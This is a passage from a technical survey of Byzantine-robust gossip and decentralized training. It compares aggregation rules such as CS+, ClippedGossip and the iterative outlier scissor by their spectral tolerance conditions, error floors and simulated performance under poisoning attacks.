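| Clipping at the b-th longest honest difference | Yes | 1 | 2b < μ2 | Under 1/3 |
| CS+ | No | 2 | 4b < μ2 | Under 1/5 |
| Geometric trimmed sum (NNA on a complete graph) | No | 4 | 8b < μ2 | Under 1/9 |
| ClippedGossip with the radius from its proof | Yes | 4 | 8b < μ2 | Under 1/9 |

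No guarantee based only on b and μ2 can cover 2b ≥ μ2, so CS+'s condition is within a factor of two of the best possible. The first row shows that clipping can reach this limit if the node is given the right radius. ClippedGossip also uses knowledge of which nodes are honest, but it does not reach the limit because its radius minimises a cruder estimate of the error. The new analysis still raises ClippedGossip's limit on a complete graph from about 3% Byzantine nodes to 11%.

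The published formula for the clipped sum has an extra factor of 1/n, where n is the number of inputs, but this must be a misprint. Suppose a node uses CS+ with b = 1 and has 50 honest neighbours, all with the same difference z. The correct sum is 50z, but with the extra factor the rule returns z. To satisfy the definition, ρ would then have to be at least 49²/50, or about 48, instead of 2. The factor would also turn the sum back into an average, which is biased on irregular networks. The proof in the appendix does not use the factor, and Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx's poster on the same work, *A Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, gives the formula without it.

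The framework also tolerates late messages. A node that waited for every neighbour could never update if a Byzantine neighbour sent nothing, so Gaucher and colleagues let it continue once the missing messages have a total weight of at most b. This at most doubles ρ, so CS+ then needs 8b < μ2. The step size η depends on μmax of the honest subgraph, which no single node can observe. A designer can use μmax of the whole network instead, since it is never smaller. With Metropolis weights, η = 1/2 is always small enough, so the designer doesn't need μmax.

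In the 2026 paper, a trusted server uses the same rules to simulate one round of robust gossip on the vectors it receives from n clients, f of them Byzantine, before applying its usual robust rule. Simulating CS+ multiplies the usual rule's error bound by 4f/(n − f), apart from a small correction, and simulating NNA multiplies it by 8f/(n − f).

### Comparison with earlier conditions

Gaucher and colleagues restate two earlier guarantees for sparse graphs in terms of b and μ2. For regular graphs, the guarantee He and colleagues proved for ClippedGossip requires cb ≤ γμ2, where c is a large constant and γ is the eigenvalue ratio μ2/μmax. The guarantee Wu and colleagues proved requires 8b√N ≤ μ2, where N is the number of honest nodes. It applies to their iterative outlier scissor (IOS), which repeatedly discards the model farthest from the current weighted average.

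The factor √N makes the IOS guarantee weaker as the network grows. On a complete graph with 100 honest nodes it allows one Byzantine node, and with 10,000 it allows 12. The condition for CS+ allows 24 and 2,499. The √N arises because Wu and colleagues measure error relative to the largest difference between a node's honest neighbours and their average. One honest node with an unusual model can set that largest difference for every other node, so the proof may count the same disagreement up to N times. In the definition of a robust sum, each honest link counts only twice.

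These are all sufficient conditions, so a network that violates one may still be safe. IOS in particular may tolerate far more Byzantine neighbours than its proof covers.

### What degree buys

The table below applies the conditions to six networks, each with 100 honest nodes in addition to the Byzantine ones, and with weight 1 on every link. The last four columns give the largest number of Byzantine neighbours an honest node can have under each condition.

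| Honest subgraph | Honest neighbours per node | μ2 | Best possible (2b < μ2) | CS+ (4b < μ2) | Trimmed sum (8b < μ2) | IOS (80b ≤ μ2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 99 | 100 | 49 | 24 | 12 | 1 |
| Two cliques, 8 cross links per node | 57 | 16 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Random graph, 10 neighbours each | 10 | about 4 | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two matched cliques | 50 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
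| 10 by 10 torus | 4 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 2 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The random graph has two possible entries because μ2 varies slightly between draws, and b = 1 for CS+ requires μ2 above 4. Even so, the random graph does better with 10 neighbours per node than the matched cliques do with 50. In the matched cliques, 49 of each node's 50 links go to its own clique and don't reduce disagreement between cliques. Seven more cross links per node raise the degree only from 50 to 57 but multiply μ2 by eight.

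A high degree is necessary but not sufficient. Unless the honest subgraph is complete, μ2 is at most the smallest number of honest neighbours of any node. CS+ needs μ2 > 4 to cover one Byzantine neighbour, so every node in an incomplete honest subgraph must have at least five honest neighbours. Rings and tori of this kind do not qualify, however many nodes they have.

Large networks need somewhat more than five. Pirani and colleagues note that in a random graph where every node has d neighbours, μ2 is close to d − 2√(d−1), which equals (√(d−1) − 1)². By the Alon–Boppana theorem, no large graph in which every node has d neighbours can do noticeably better. The best-connected large networks of this kind therefore need about the following numbers of honest neighbours per node for CS+:

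| Byzantine neighbours per node | Honest neighbours needed | Byzantine share of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 8% |
| 2 | 16 | 11% |
| 10 | 55 | 15% |

The share approaches one fifth as the degree grows, the same limit as on a complete graph. These numbers don't depend on the size of the network, so a well-mixed network of a million honest nodes with 55 honest neighbours each could tolerate 10 Byzantine neighbours per node. The two cliques with eight cross links have a slightly higher degree, 57, but tolerate only three Byzantine neighbours per node. Under the best possible condition, 2b < μ2, tolerating one Byzantine neighbour requires seven honest ones instead of 11.

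In a sparse network, the guarantee depends on the links being spread evenly enough to avoid a bottleneck. It also requires a limit on b, and all the figures above assume that no honest node has more Byzantine neighbours than that limit.

### Vertex connectivity and r-robust graphs

The spectral condition also implies the older kinds of connectivity. Removing k nodes lowers μ2 by at most k, and disconnecting a graph lowers it to 0, so μ2 is at most the vertex connectivity for every incomplete graph. Pirani and colleagues state this inequality without excluding complete graphs, but a complete graph of 100 nodes has μ2 = 100 and a vertex connectivity of 99. So any incomplete honest subgraph that satisfies 4b < μ2 has a vertex connectivity above 4b.

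Gaucher and colleagues suggest studying how algebraic connectivity relates to the r-robust graphs that trimming needs. One direction of this relationship follows from results already collected in *Robustness and Algebraic Connectivity of Random Interdependent Networks* (Shahrivar, Pirani and Sundaram, 2015). The proof relies on counting the links that leave a group of nodes.

Let the honest subgraph have n nodes, and take a group of s of them, with s at most n/2. Give each node in the group the value n − s and every other node the value −s, so that the values sum to zero. Only links that leave the group join nodes with different values, and each such difference is n. The smallest possible ratio of the squared differences to the squared values is μ2, so

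n² × (links leaving the group) ≥ μ2 × s(n − s)n

Since n − s is at least n/2, at least μ2 s/2 links leave the group, so its nodes have on average at least μ2/2 neighbours outside it. If μ2 > 2F, this average is above F, so some node has at least F + 1 outside neighbours. Of any two disjoint groups, at least one contains no more than half the nodes, so the subgraph is (F+1)-robust.

W-MSR brings the honest nodes to agreement exactly when the honest subgraph is (F+1)-robust, where F is the number of Byzantine neighbours that each honest node allows for. It therefore reaches agreement on every unit-weight network with 2b < μ2, including all those that CS+ covers. On the two cliques with eight cross links, W-MSR tolerates seven Byzantine neighbours per node, while CS+ is guaranteed to tolerate only three. However, under W-MSR the honest nodes may agree on a value far from their average, whereas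 the CS+ theorem guarantees a smaller error.

However, a robust graph can have a small algebraic connectivity μ2. The widened ring of 100 nodes, each linked to the three nearest on either side, is 3-robust. If all 100 nodes are honest, W-MSR can handle two Byzantine neighbours per node. But μ2 is only 0.055, about 70 times too small for CS+ to handle even one. Shahrivar and colleagues compare the measures by splitting a graph into two groups of nodes. If the graph is r-connected, the nodes of one group together have at least r neighbours outside it. If it is r-robust, a single node in one of the groups has at least r outside neighbours. A third measure, the isoperimetric constant, is the smallest average number of outside links per node over all groups of up to half the nodes, and μ2 is at most twice that constant. On the ring, a node at the end of a long arc has three outside neighbours,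 but most nodes in the arc have none, so the average and μ2 are both small.

The one-way link is useful in practice because μ2 is easy to compute, while deciding whether a graph is r-robust is coNP-complete. Lee and Panagou point out that some control methods keep a network r-robust indirectly, by keeping its algebraic connectivity high. They cite the same bound, r ≥ ⌈μ2/2⌉.

Shahrivar and colleagues also studied networks made of several communities with random links between them. If these links are dense enough, μ2 grows in proportion to the average number of them per node, however the links inside each community are arranged. Adding links between clusters therefore helps protect a tightly clustered network.

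### Many rounds of gossip

The theorem covers only the error after a single round, and one round rarely brings nodes on a sparse graph close to agreement. Over many rounds, the shifts in the honest nodes' average can add up, as they can with ClippedGossip.

Let q = 2ρb/μ2 be the share of the permitted Byzantine weight that the attackers use, and let γ be the eigenvalue ratio μ2/μmax. With η = 1/μmax, each round multiplies V, the honest nodes' squared disagreement, by at most 1 − γ(1 − q), so they converge to agreement if q < 1. In the same round, the average moves by at most √(γq) times √V. The possible shifts therefore shrink from round to round and add up to a finite distance. Gaucher and colleagues proved that after any number of rounds

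‖x̄(t) − x̄(0)‖² ≤ 4q V(0) / (γ(1 − q)²)

The bound can be larger than V(0), in which case the nodes may agree on a point further from the original average than they were at the start.

Suppose 100 honest nodes use CS+ and each has one Byzantine neighbour. The table uses the exact sum of the shifts, which for the two cliques is slightly smaller than the value given by the formula above and for the complete graph is much smaller.

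| Honest subgraph | q | γ | Squared error after one round, at most | Squared shift of the average after many rounds, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 0.04 | 1 | 4% of V(0) | 6% of V(0) |
| Two cliques, 8 cross links per node | 0.25 | 0.24 | 82% of V(0) | 660% of V(0) |

On the two cliques, a single round is sure to help, but the bound for many rounds is useless. When γ is small, that bound is below V(0) only if q is less than roughly γ/4. For CS+ this means b < μ2²/(16μmax), which is again quadratic in μ2. The linear condition 4b < μ2 guarantees that one round helps, but guaranteeing that the final agreement is also an improvement still depends on the eigenvalue ratio.

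The bound adds up the worst possible shift in every round, and a real attack may do much less. Suppose one of the two cliques holds 0 and the other holds D, and the Byzantine neighbours push every honest node downwards as hard as CS+ permits. In the first round, the clique at 0 moves up by 7ηD, because eight honest neighbours pull each node up and one Byzantine neighbour pulls it down. The other clique moves down by 9ηD. The gap shrinks by 16ηD and the average falls by ηD, and the same proportions hold in every later round, so the average has moved by D/16 when the gap closes. Each node started D/2 from the average, so the final squared error is 1/64 of V(0), or about 1.6%. The general bound is about 400 times too high for this attack, though other starting values and attacks could do more damage.

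### The remaining factor of two

Gaucher and colleagues leave open whether any practical rule can achieve ρ = 1. No rule can have ρ < 1, since that would contradict the impossibility result. The ideal clipping rule reaches ρ = 1 by clipping honest differences of total weight exactly b. CS+ clips 2b neighbours because it cannot tell which are Byzantine. If these include all b Byzantine neighbours, the other b are honest. But if the Byzantine neighbours send values close to the node's own, all 2b may be honest.

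This weakness is in the method itself, not only in the proof. Take two large cliques, one holding 0 and the other 1, where every node has three neighbours in the other clique and two Byzantine neighbours. Here b = 2 and μ2 = 6, so the network satisfies 2b < μ2 but not 4b < μ2. Each Byzantine node sends every neighbour that neighbour's own value. A node at 0 then sees only three non-zero differences, so the fourth largest, which sets its clipping radius, is zero. It clips every difference to zero and never moves. The same happens at every other honest node. In general, this attack blocks CS+ on two cliques whenever each node has fewer than 2b cross links, or equivalently when μ2 < 4b.

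The node in this example can infer that at least one honest neighbour holds a different value, because three of its neighbours disagree with it and at most two are Byzantine. With the ideal radius, the node would clip nothing and take a full step towards the other clique.

Knowing the network's layout can sometimes replace knowing which neighbours are honest. On the three-clique graphs from the impossibility proof, a node that knows the layout knows that one of the other two cliques is Byzantine. It has 2b neighbours in those cliques, b of them Byzantine, so clipping all 2b clips b honest neighbours and gives ρ = 1. Nobody has found a rule that does as well on general graphs without such knowledge, or proved that none exists.

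## From agreement to training: error floors and speed

When honest nodes only average their models, their disagreement shrinks, and so does the attackers' influence. In training, every gradient step moves the honest models apart again because each node trains on its own data, and Byzantine nodes can send harmful models that look like part of that spread. Guarantees for training therefore usually include an error floor, which is error that remains however long training lasts.

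### Why a smaller learning rate does not help

The theorems use two measures of how much gradients vary. Noise, σ², is the variance from random batches. Heterogeneity, ζ², is the average squared difference between an honest node's exact gradient and the gradient of f, the average of the honest losses. The theorems bound the squared length of the gradient of f, averaged over the rounds. This does not guarantee the best model, because a neural network's loss has many stationary points, where the gradient is zero.

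In this example, the two cliques of 50 honest nodes have eight cross links per node, and each honest node has one Byzantine neighbour. Nodes in clique A have the loss x²/2, which pulls x towards 0, and nodes in clique B have (x − 16)²/2, which pulls it towards 16. The best shared value is 8. Each node's gradient always differs from the average gradient by 8, so ζ² = 64.

Suppose the nodes use CS+ and face the same downward attack as when they were only averaging. Gossip again moves clique A up by 7 units for every 9 that it moves clique B down. The models settle where gossip cancels each clique's gradient step, so the pulls towards 0 and 16 must be in the ratio 7 to 9, which happens at x = 7 when the cliques nearly agree. Halving the learning rate halves the gap between the cliques but does not change the ratio, so with a small learning rate the nodes agree almost perfectly on the wrong value.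 The squared gradient there is 1, or ζ²/64.

The same reasoning gives a general bound. Let the disagreement be the root-mean-square distance of the honest models from their average. Suppose one round of averaging multiplies it by at most 1 − s, and the attackers can shift the honest average by at most a times the disagreement. A gradient step with learning rate η adds at most about ηζ, so the disagreement before averaging settles at no more than ηζ/s. The attackers can then shift the average by aηζ/s per round. The honest gradient step is also proportional to η, so the shift acts like an error of aζ/s in the gradient itself. For small learning rates, and with the noise averaged out,

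floor ≤ a²ζ²/s²

### The floor on a complete graph

Training can have an error floor even on a complete graph. Suppose 90 of 100 nodes have the loss x²/2 and the other ten have (x − 10)²/2. If all 100 are honest, the best x is 1 and ζ² is 9. If the ten are Byzantine and only pretend to have such data, the best x is 0. The messages are identical in both cases, so any algorithm's answer is off by at least 0.5 in one of them, and the squared gradient there is at least 0.25. For comparison, δζ² is 0.9 when δ = 10%, the fraction of nodes that may be Byzantine.

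He et al. give the floor for fully connected networks as Θ(δζ²), meaning it is proportional to δζ². The floor disappears if all honest nodes have the same data distribution. They add that overparameterised models, which are large enough to fit every node's data at once, can also avoid it if the differences between the nodes' gradients shrink along with the gradient of f.

A node that trains alone stops where its own gradient is zero. The gradient of f there equals the difference between f's gradient and the node's own, and its squared length is typically about ζ². In the two-clique example it is exactly 64. A guarantee with a floor above ζ² therefore does not show that communicating is better than training alone.

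### Theorem III and the factor 1/γ²

Theorem III of He and colleagues extends their averaging result to training with ClippedGossip. If δ_max is at most of order γ², the average squared gradient falls to

δ_max ζ²/γ² + ε

up to constant factors, where ε can be as small as desired if training lasts long enough. The general bound explains this form. In Theorem I, the shrinkage is s = γ − c√δ_max and the shift is a = c√δ_max. If c√δ_max is at most γ/2, the floor is at most 4c²δ_maxζ²/γ².

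The factor 1/γ² raises the error floor on sparse graphs. He and colleagues report γ = 0.131 for a torus with nine honest nodes, which gives a factor of about 58. For their two cliques joined by a single link, the factor is about 4,200, and adding a second link reduces it to about 1,200. With a Byzantine weight of 1%, the floor before constants would be 0.01ζ² on a complete graph, 0.58ζ² on the torus and 42ζ² on the cliques with one link. The last figure is only an extrapolation, because the theorem no longer applies once the floor reaches the order of ζ², and 1% is about 40 times γ² on that graph.

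The honest models converge to one another. He and colleagues bound the models' average squared distance from their mean by a multiple of ζ²/(γ²(T + 1)) after T rounds. The error floor therefore measures the quality of the model that the nodes agree on.

The theorem also gives the number of rounds needed to reach a given ε, which with n honest nodes is of order

(σ²/ε²)(1/n + δ_max) + ζ/(γε^(3/2)) + σ^(2/3)/(γ^(2/3)ε^(4/3)) + 1/(γε)

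This form agrees with the paper's comparison with earlier work, but the theorem as printed has an extra 1/n in the first term. That term, which does not contain γ, dominates when ε is small. A sparse graph therefore slows early training but matters less as the required accuracy rises. Attackers, however, permanently limit the benefit of adding nodes. With δ_max = 1%, even an unlimited number of honest nodes would reduce the first term only as much as 100 nodes would without attackers.

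### Two uses of momentum

Momentum replaces each node's gradient with a running average of its recent gradients:

m_i(t+1) = (1 − α) m_i(t) + α g_i

With α = 0.1, this cuts the variance of independent noise to about 5% of its original value. Without this averaging, Byzantine nodes could hide within the noise even if all honest nodes had identical data, and their small pushes in the same direction every round would add up. Averaging over time does not remove heterogeneity, because a node with unusual data has an unusual gradient in every round. This is why the floor in Theorem III contains ζ² but not σ².

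He et al. set α in proportion to the learning rate, so with smaller steps, momentum averages gradients over more rounds. Momentum also speeds up training when there are no attackers. The third term in the number of rounds replaces the σ/(√γ ε^(3/2)) term of an earlier analysis, and is smaller than that term when gradients are noisy and the required accuracy is high.

### One gossip round per gradient step, or many

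Gaucher and colleagues give two results for training with their robust gossip rules in Corollary 4.8, one with a single gossip round after each gradient step and one with many. As in their averaging bound, q is 2ρb/μ2 and γ is the eigenvalue ratio. The corollary prints q without b, which must be a misprint, since the ratio would then not depend on the attackers. Both results need q < 1. The bound on the average squared gradient after T gradient steps is the sum of a noise term and a floor, here without constants:

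| Gossip rounds per gradient step | Noise term | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lσ / (γ(1 − q)√T) | ζ² / (γ²(1 − q)²) |
| About 1/(γ(1 − q)), times a logarithmic factor | Lσ√q / (√γ(1 − q)√T) | qζ² / (γ(1 − q)²) |

L limits how quickly the gradients can change. The last floor has 1 − q in the main text, but the proof in the appendix gives (1 − q)².

On the two cliques with eight cross links, where CS+ has q = 0.25 and γ = 0.24, the extra communication lowers the error floor from about 30ζ² to 1.8ζ². Each gradient step takes five or six gossip rounds, multiplied by the logarithmic factor. The noise term also falls by a factor of four, so reaching a given noise level takes about one-sixteenth as many gradient steps. If the logarithmic factor is small, the nodes send fewer messages in total.

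The one-round floor cannot be the true one, however, because it does not vanish when there are no attackers. Ordinary gossip training has no floor in that case, as Theorem III confirms when δ_max is zero. Gaucher and colleagues obtained their result by inserting their averaging guarantee into a general theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), and this step loses the factor q. The bound a²ζ²/s² keeps it. One round of robust gossip has a² = γq and s of at least γ(1 − q)/2, so its floor is at most

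4qζ² / (γ(1 − q)²)

This floor has the same form as the one for many rounds. Extra gossip therefore does not improve the provable floor when learning rates are small, but it keeps the models closer together, so the nodes can take larger gradient steps.

The floor still grows with the square of the bottleneck, because q/γ equals 2ρbμmax/μ2². For CS+, the floor is below ζ² only if b is less than about μ2²/(16μmax), the same quadratic limit as for many rounds of pure averaging. The linear condition 4b < μ2 ensures that training settles near some stationary point, but not that the result is better than training alone. On the two cliques, the bound is 7.3ζ², while the attack that moved the nodes from 8 to 7 caused an error of only ζ²/64.

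### A condition for any rule

Wu and colleagues give a condition that applies to any aggregation rule. They compare a rule's output at each node with a weighted average that the node could have calculated if it had known which neighbours were honest. The weights of these ideal averages form an N by N matrix W, where N is the number of honest nodes. The rule's contraction constant, written κ here, is the largest possible distance between its output and the ideal average, divided by the distance from that average to the farthest honest model in the neighbourhood. Their theorem guarantees that the honest nodes stay close together if

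κ < λ / (8√N)

where λ measures how quickly averaging with W reduces disagreement. It is 1 for a complete graph with equal weights and close to 0 for a graph with a bottleneck.

The floor is then of order

(κ²N + χ²)(1 + Δ)(σ² + ζ²)

where ζ² is now the largest squared difference between an honest node's gradient and that of f, not the average. The κ²N part is the damage from attacks and from the rule itself. Δ measures the effect of disagreement between nodes and rises steeply near the limit on κ. On a complete graph it is 0 when κ = 0 and 48 when κ is half the limit. The noise σ² appears in the floor because the basic algorithm has no momentum, and Wu and colleagues note that momentum could remove it.

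The χ² part measures how unequally W weights the nodes. It is the average squared difference between the column sums of W and 1, where a node's column sum is the total weight that all nodes, including itself, place on it. On the star with a hub and three outer nodes, equal weighting gives the hub a column sum of 1.75 and each outer node 0.75, so χ² is about 0.19. With Metropolis weights every column sum is 1, so χ² is zero.

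A good rule therefore needs a small κ and equal column sums. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum always have κ above 1, even on a complete graph. The trimmed mean can have a small κ, but its column sums are generally unequal on incomplete graphs.

### Iterative outlier scissor

Wu and colleagues designed the iterative outlier scissor (IOS) to meet both requirements. A node that allows for q_n Byzantine neighbours does the following:

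1. It calculates the weighted average of its own model and those it has received, using Metropolis weights.
2. It discards the neighbour's model that is farthest from this average. It never discards its own.
3. It repeats these steps with the remaining models until it has discarded q_n of them, and adopts the weighted average of the rest.

For example, suppose a node holds 4, receives 5, 6 and 2,990, and gives all four values equal weight. The first average is about 751, so with q_n = 1 the node discards 2,990 and moves to 5.

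If the q_n largest neighbour weights sum to w < 1/3, the column sums are equal and κ is at most 12w/(1 − 3w). Together with the limit on κ, this bound means that on a complete graph the guarantee covers a single Byzantine node only if there are more than about 9,200 honest ones. The restatement by Gaucher and colleagues, which allows one Byzantine node among 100 honest ones, leaves out the factor of 12.

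IOS tolerates far more in simulation. Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using ten honest and two Byzantine nodes. The network was a "two-castle" graph, which has two dense groups with many links between them. Each node had images of only one digit. The table shows the honest nodes' average accuracy in per cent.

| Rule | No attack | Sign-flipping | Isolation | A little is enough |
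|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted mean | 91.7 | 49.0 | 10.0 | 91.1 |
| Geometric median | 89.3 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 88.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 91.7 | 72.0 | 58.5 | 77.9 |
| ClippedGossip, fixed radius | 91.7 | 49.0 | 86.1 | 91.1 |
| IOS | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 82.8 |

In the sign-flipping attack, Byzantine nodes send the negative of the honest neighbours' average. In the isolation attack, they send messages that make a plain average equal the receiving node's own model, as if it had no neighbours. In the "a little is enough" attack, they send models with shifts small enough to fall within the normal spread of the honest models. IOS almost completely defeated the first two attacks but lost nine points to the third, which barely affected plain averaging. When every node had images of all ten digits, nodes training alone reached 90.2%, so that version of the test is a poor measure of the value of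 communication.

A second network, the "octopus" graph, isolated the effect of unequal column sums. Wu and colleagues based IOS on FABA, which discards outliers in the same way but gives all the remaining models equal weight. Under sign-flipping, FABA reached 89.3% and IOS reached 90.2%.

### The start-up cost of a sparse graph

The terms with γ in Theorem III make training slow at first on a sparse graph. Li, Cao and Song (2026), in *Improving the Robustness-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning over Sparse Networks*, study the length of this slow phase, which they call transient complexity. For existing robust versions of gossip training, they put it on the order of the inverse spectral gap to the sixth power, so halving the gap multiplies it by 64. On the torus, where the gap is 0.131, the inverse gap to the sixth power is about 200,000.

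Part of the delay comes from heterogeneity, because each gradient step pulls a node back towards its own data. Exact Diffusion counteracts this with a running correction at each node. But if the node uses a robust rule, the rule's errors accumulate in the correction from round to round. Li and colleagues' method, BRED, scales down each update of the correction to limit this build-up. When the Byzantine fraction δ is small, BRED's start-up time grows only with the square of the inverse gap, which is about 58 on the torus.

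The attackers lengthen BRED's start-up time by an amount of order δ² times the sixth power of the inverse gap. BRED-M, a version with momentum, reduces the sixth power to the fourth. The added time exceeds the attack-free start-up time when δ is above the square of the gap for BRED, but only when δ is above the gap itself for BRED-M.

### Cutting off suspected nodes

A robust rule limits the influence of Byzantine nodes in every round but never removes them. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, instead try to identify them once and cut them off. Their method, DRSGD-ByMI, has three phases:

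1. The nodes train for a while with an existing robust rule, until their models are close together.
2. Each node calculates two gradients from separate halves of a reserved batch of data and sends both to its neighbours. A neighbour's score is, in the simplest version, the inner product of its two gradients' deviations from a robust average. Each node stops listening to neighbours with high scores.
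3. Training continues with plain weighted averaging on the remaining links.

An honest neighbour's two deviations come from independent noise, so its score is as likely to be negative as positive. If a neighbour's data follow a different distribution, both gradients deviate in the same direction and the score is large and positive. The negative scores can therefore be used to estimate how many honest neighbours have high scores by chance. For example, if ten neighbours score above some threshold r and two score below −r, about two of the ten are probably honest. Each node picks the lowest threshold that keeps the estimated share of honest neighbours among the high scorers within a set limit, which is 20% in the experiments.

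After the cuts, some links carry messages in only one direction and the column sums become unequal. Each node corrects for this by rescaling its gradient steps. If every honest node has cut off all its Byzantine neighbours and the honest nodes can still all reach one another, the average squared gradient falls at a rate of 1/√(m_g K) with no error floor, where m_g is the number of honest nodes and K is the number of rounds. Training without attackers has the same rate.

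These conditions are demanding because the honest nodes must all draw their data from one distribution. Otherwise, an honest node with unusual data would look like an attacker, as in the 100-node example above. But when they do share a distribution, ζ² is close to zero, and so is the floor in Theorem III. The test also happens only once, so a Byzantine node that behaves well during it can attack plain averaging afterwards.

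The honest nodes must also remain connected after wrongly cutting some honest links. Zhang, Qian and colleagues prove that this is likely on random graphs, but their theorem does not cover sparse graphs because it requires an average of more than 4(ln m)³ neighbours per node in a network of m honest nodes. That is about 10,500 neighbours in a network of a million honest nodes, and networks with fewer than about 1,600 cannot meet the requirement.

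Their experiments used 150 nodes, 20% of them Byzantine, on random graphs that linked each pair with probability one half. In the main comparisons on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the honest nodes identified at least 99% of their Byzantine neighbours on average, but up to 40% of the neighbours they cut off were honest. Under one attack on MNIST, adding the identification step raised the accuracy of IOS from 10.9% to 97.4%, but that of BALANCE, another robust rule, only from 97.2% to 97.3%. In some other tests the nodes missed some attackers, and accuracy fell sharply.

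### When plain averaging wins

Robust rules can also do more harm than good when the attackers are weak. In label poisoning, some nodes train on wrongly labelled data but otherwise follow the protocol, so each sends the model it actually trained to all its neighbours. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* compares robust rules with plain averaging in this setting.

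If the gossip weights preserve the average, one poisoned node among ten contributes a tenth of the average gradient, wherever it sits in the network. The error floor for plain averaging is therefore of order δ²A², where δ is the share of poisoned nodes in the whole network and A is the largest distance of a poisoned node's gradient from the gradient of f. A sparse graph slows convergence but does not affect the floor.

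A robust rule compares only a node's own neighbourhood, so its floor depends on δ_max, here the largest share of poisoned nodes that any honest node sees among its own and its neighbours' models. If the honest nodes' data differ so much that A is comparable to ξ, the largest distance of an honest node's gradient from that of f, the floors are of order δ_max²ξ² for the best robust rules and δ²ξ² for plain averaging. The lower bound for robust rules covers IOS and the trimmed mean, but not ClippedGossip. Given such strong heterogeneity, plain averaging can win in three cases:

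- The share of poisoned nodes in the whole network is smaller than the largest share in any honest node's neighbourhood.
- The poisoned nodes cut the honest ones into separate groups.
- The honest subgraph is sparse and some honest nodes have a high share of poisoned neighbours.

The experiments tested each case on a network of ten nodes, one of them poisoned by reversing the order of its labels, so that a 0 became a 9. They used a simple classifier on MNIST and a larger neural network, ResNet18, on the image dataset CIFAR-100. On a two-castle graph, the poisoned share is 1/10 overall and at most 1/9 locally, so the theory predicts only a small advantage. Plain averaging was among the best rules when each node had its own classes of images, but IOS and FABA did better when the data differed mildly between nodes.

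On a line of nodes, deleting the poisoned one splits the honest nodes into two groups. When the nodes had separate classes, IOS and the trimmed mean lost much of their accuracy, while plain averaging did best because the poisoned node still relayed information between the two sides. On a fan graph, the honest nodes form a line and the poisoned node is linked to all of them, so it makes up a third of what the end nodes average. The predicted error floor for robust rules is about 11 times that for plain averaging. Plain averaging again did best when the nodes had separate classes, but robust rules did better when all nodes had similar data.

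Plain averaging has this advantage only if the poisoned nodes send their real models. In Wu and colleagues' two-castle experiment, two Byzantine nodes sent random noise around the honest average, which reduced plain averaging's accuracy from 91.7% to 15.8%, while IOS stayed at 91.7%.

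## Simulated training on sparse graphs

Worst-case bounds can be far too pessimistic, so researchers also train models on simulated networks, where one program runs every node, honest or Byzantine, and passes the messages between them. Each simulation shows the effect of a particular attack on a particular graph, which may be much less severe than the worst case allowed by the proofs.

### Two cliques and no attackers

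He and colleagues first measured how much robust rules hurt training when no node attacks. They joined two cliques of ten honest nodes by a single link and trained a small neural network on MNIST for 900 rounds. The nodes in clique A had only images of the digits 0 to 4, and those in clique B had only 5 to 9, so clique A could learn about the digits 5 to 9 only through the link.

They compared plain gossip and ClippedGossip with the geometric median, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean and MOZI, which its developers later renamed UBAR. A UBAR node selects the neighbours' models closest to its own, then keeps only those that do at least as well as its own on a batch of its data. They scored each method by the test accuracy of the average of clique A's models.

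The geometric median, the trimmed mean and UBAR all stalled at 50% accuracy, the score of a model that recognizes only five of the ten digits. ClippedGossip learned as fast as plain gossip. The difference disappeared when every node had images of all ten digits, because clique A could then learn all of them from its own data.

The three rules failed for the same reason that W-MSR stalls on the matched cliques. The node at clique A's end of the bridge compares ten similar models, including its own, with one model from clique B, and rejects the one from B. UBAR's second check makes this worse, because a model trained on the digits 5 to 9 does badly on images of 0 to 4. Although these runs had no attackers, the trimmed mean must have discarded at least one value at each end, since otherwise it would be an ordinary average. An engineer who cannot rule out an attack would have to do the same.

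He and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was bucketing, in which a node randomly pairs the models it has received, averages each pair and applies its robust rule to the averages. This raised the trimmed mean above 50%, though it still trailed ClippedGossip. The geometric median gained only one percentage point and UBAR hardly changed. The second remedy was to add another randomly placed link between the cliques, which raised the spectral gap γ from 0.0154 to 0.0286. Plain gossip and ClippedGossip learned faster, but the other three rules stayed at 50%. All three exceeded 50% only when the two remedies were combined.

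A second link between the cliques nearly doubles γ, but unless it shares an endpoint with the first, every node still has at most one neighbour in the other clique. A rule that rejects outliers then performs no better, because that neighbour is as outnumbered as before. Clipping does improve, because its performance depends on the total flow between the cliques. He and colleagues recommend adding random links along with ClippedGossip, but this experiment suggests that doing so helps much less with rules that discard whole models.

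They also trained a larger network, VGG-11, on CIFAR-10 images, again on two cliques of ten with no attackers. This time every node's data came from the same distribution. With the geometric median and the trimmed mean, averaging the models within either clique gave more than 80% accuracy, but averaging all 20 models gave less than 30%. Each clique had reached a good solution, but the two solutions were so different that their average was a poor model. This matters most to users who need a single shared model. With ClippedGossip, the average of all 20 models did at least as well as the averages within each clique.

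### Two attackers on a small-world graph and a torus

For the runs with attackers, He and colleagues used two graphs that are less extreme than the bridge. The small-world graph starts as a ring of ten honest nodes and moves each link to a random place with probability 0.15. The torus has nine honest nodes in a 3 by 3 grid. They attached two Byzantine nodes to randomly chosen honest nodes in each graph. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) notes that research in this field typically treats the placement of Byzantine nodes as secondary.

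The honest nodes had different data, and the attackers tried "a little is enough" and three other strategies:

- In inner product manipulation, they sent a small multiple of the honest average with its sign reversed.
- In label-flipping, they trained on wrong labels.
- In bit-flipping, they reversed the sign of their updates.

ClippedGossip did best across all attacks on both graphs, with the geometric median second. Every rule generally did better on the torus than on the small-world graph. He and colleagues give γ as 0.131 for the torus and 0.084 for the small-world graph. The geometric median did well here but failed on the two cliques, which suggests that avoiding a severe bottleneck matters more to its performance than having many neighbours.

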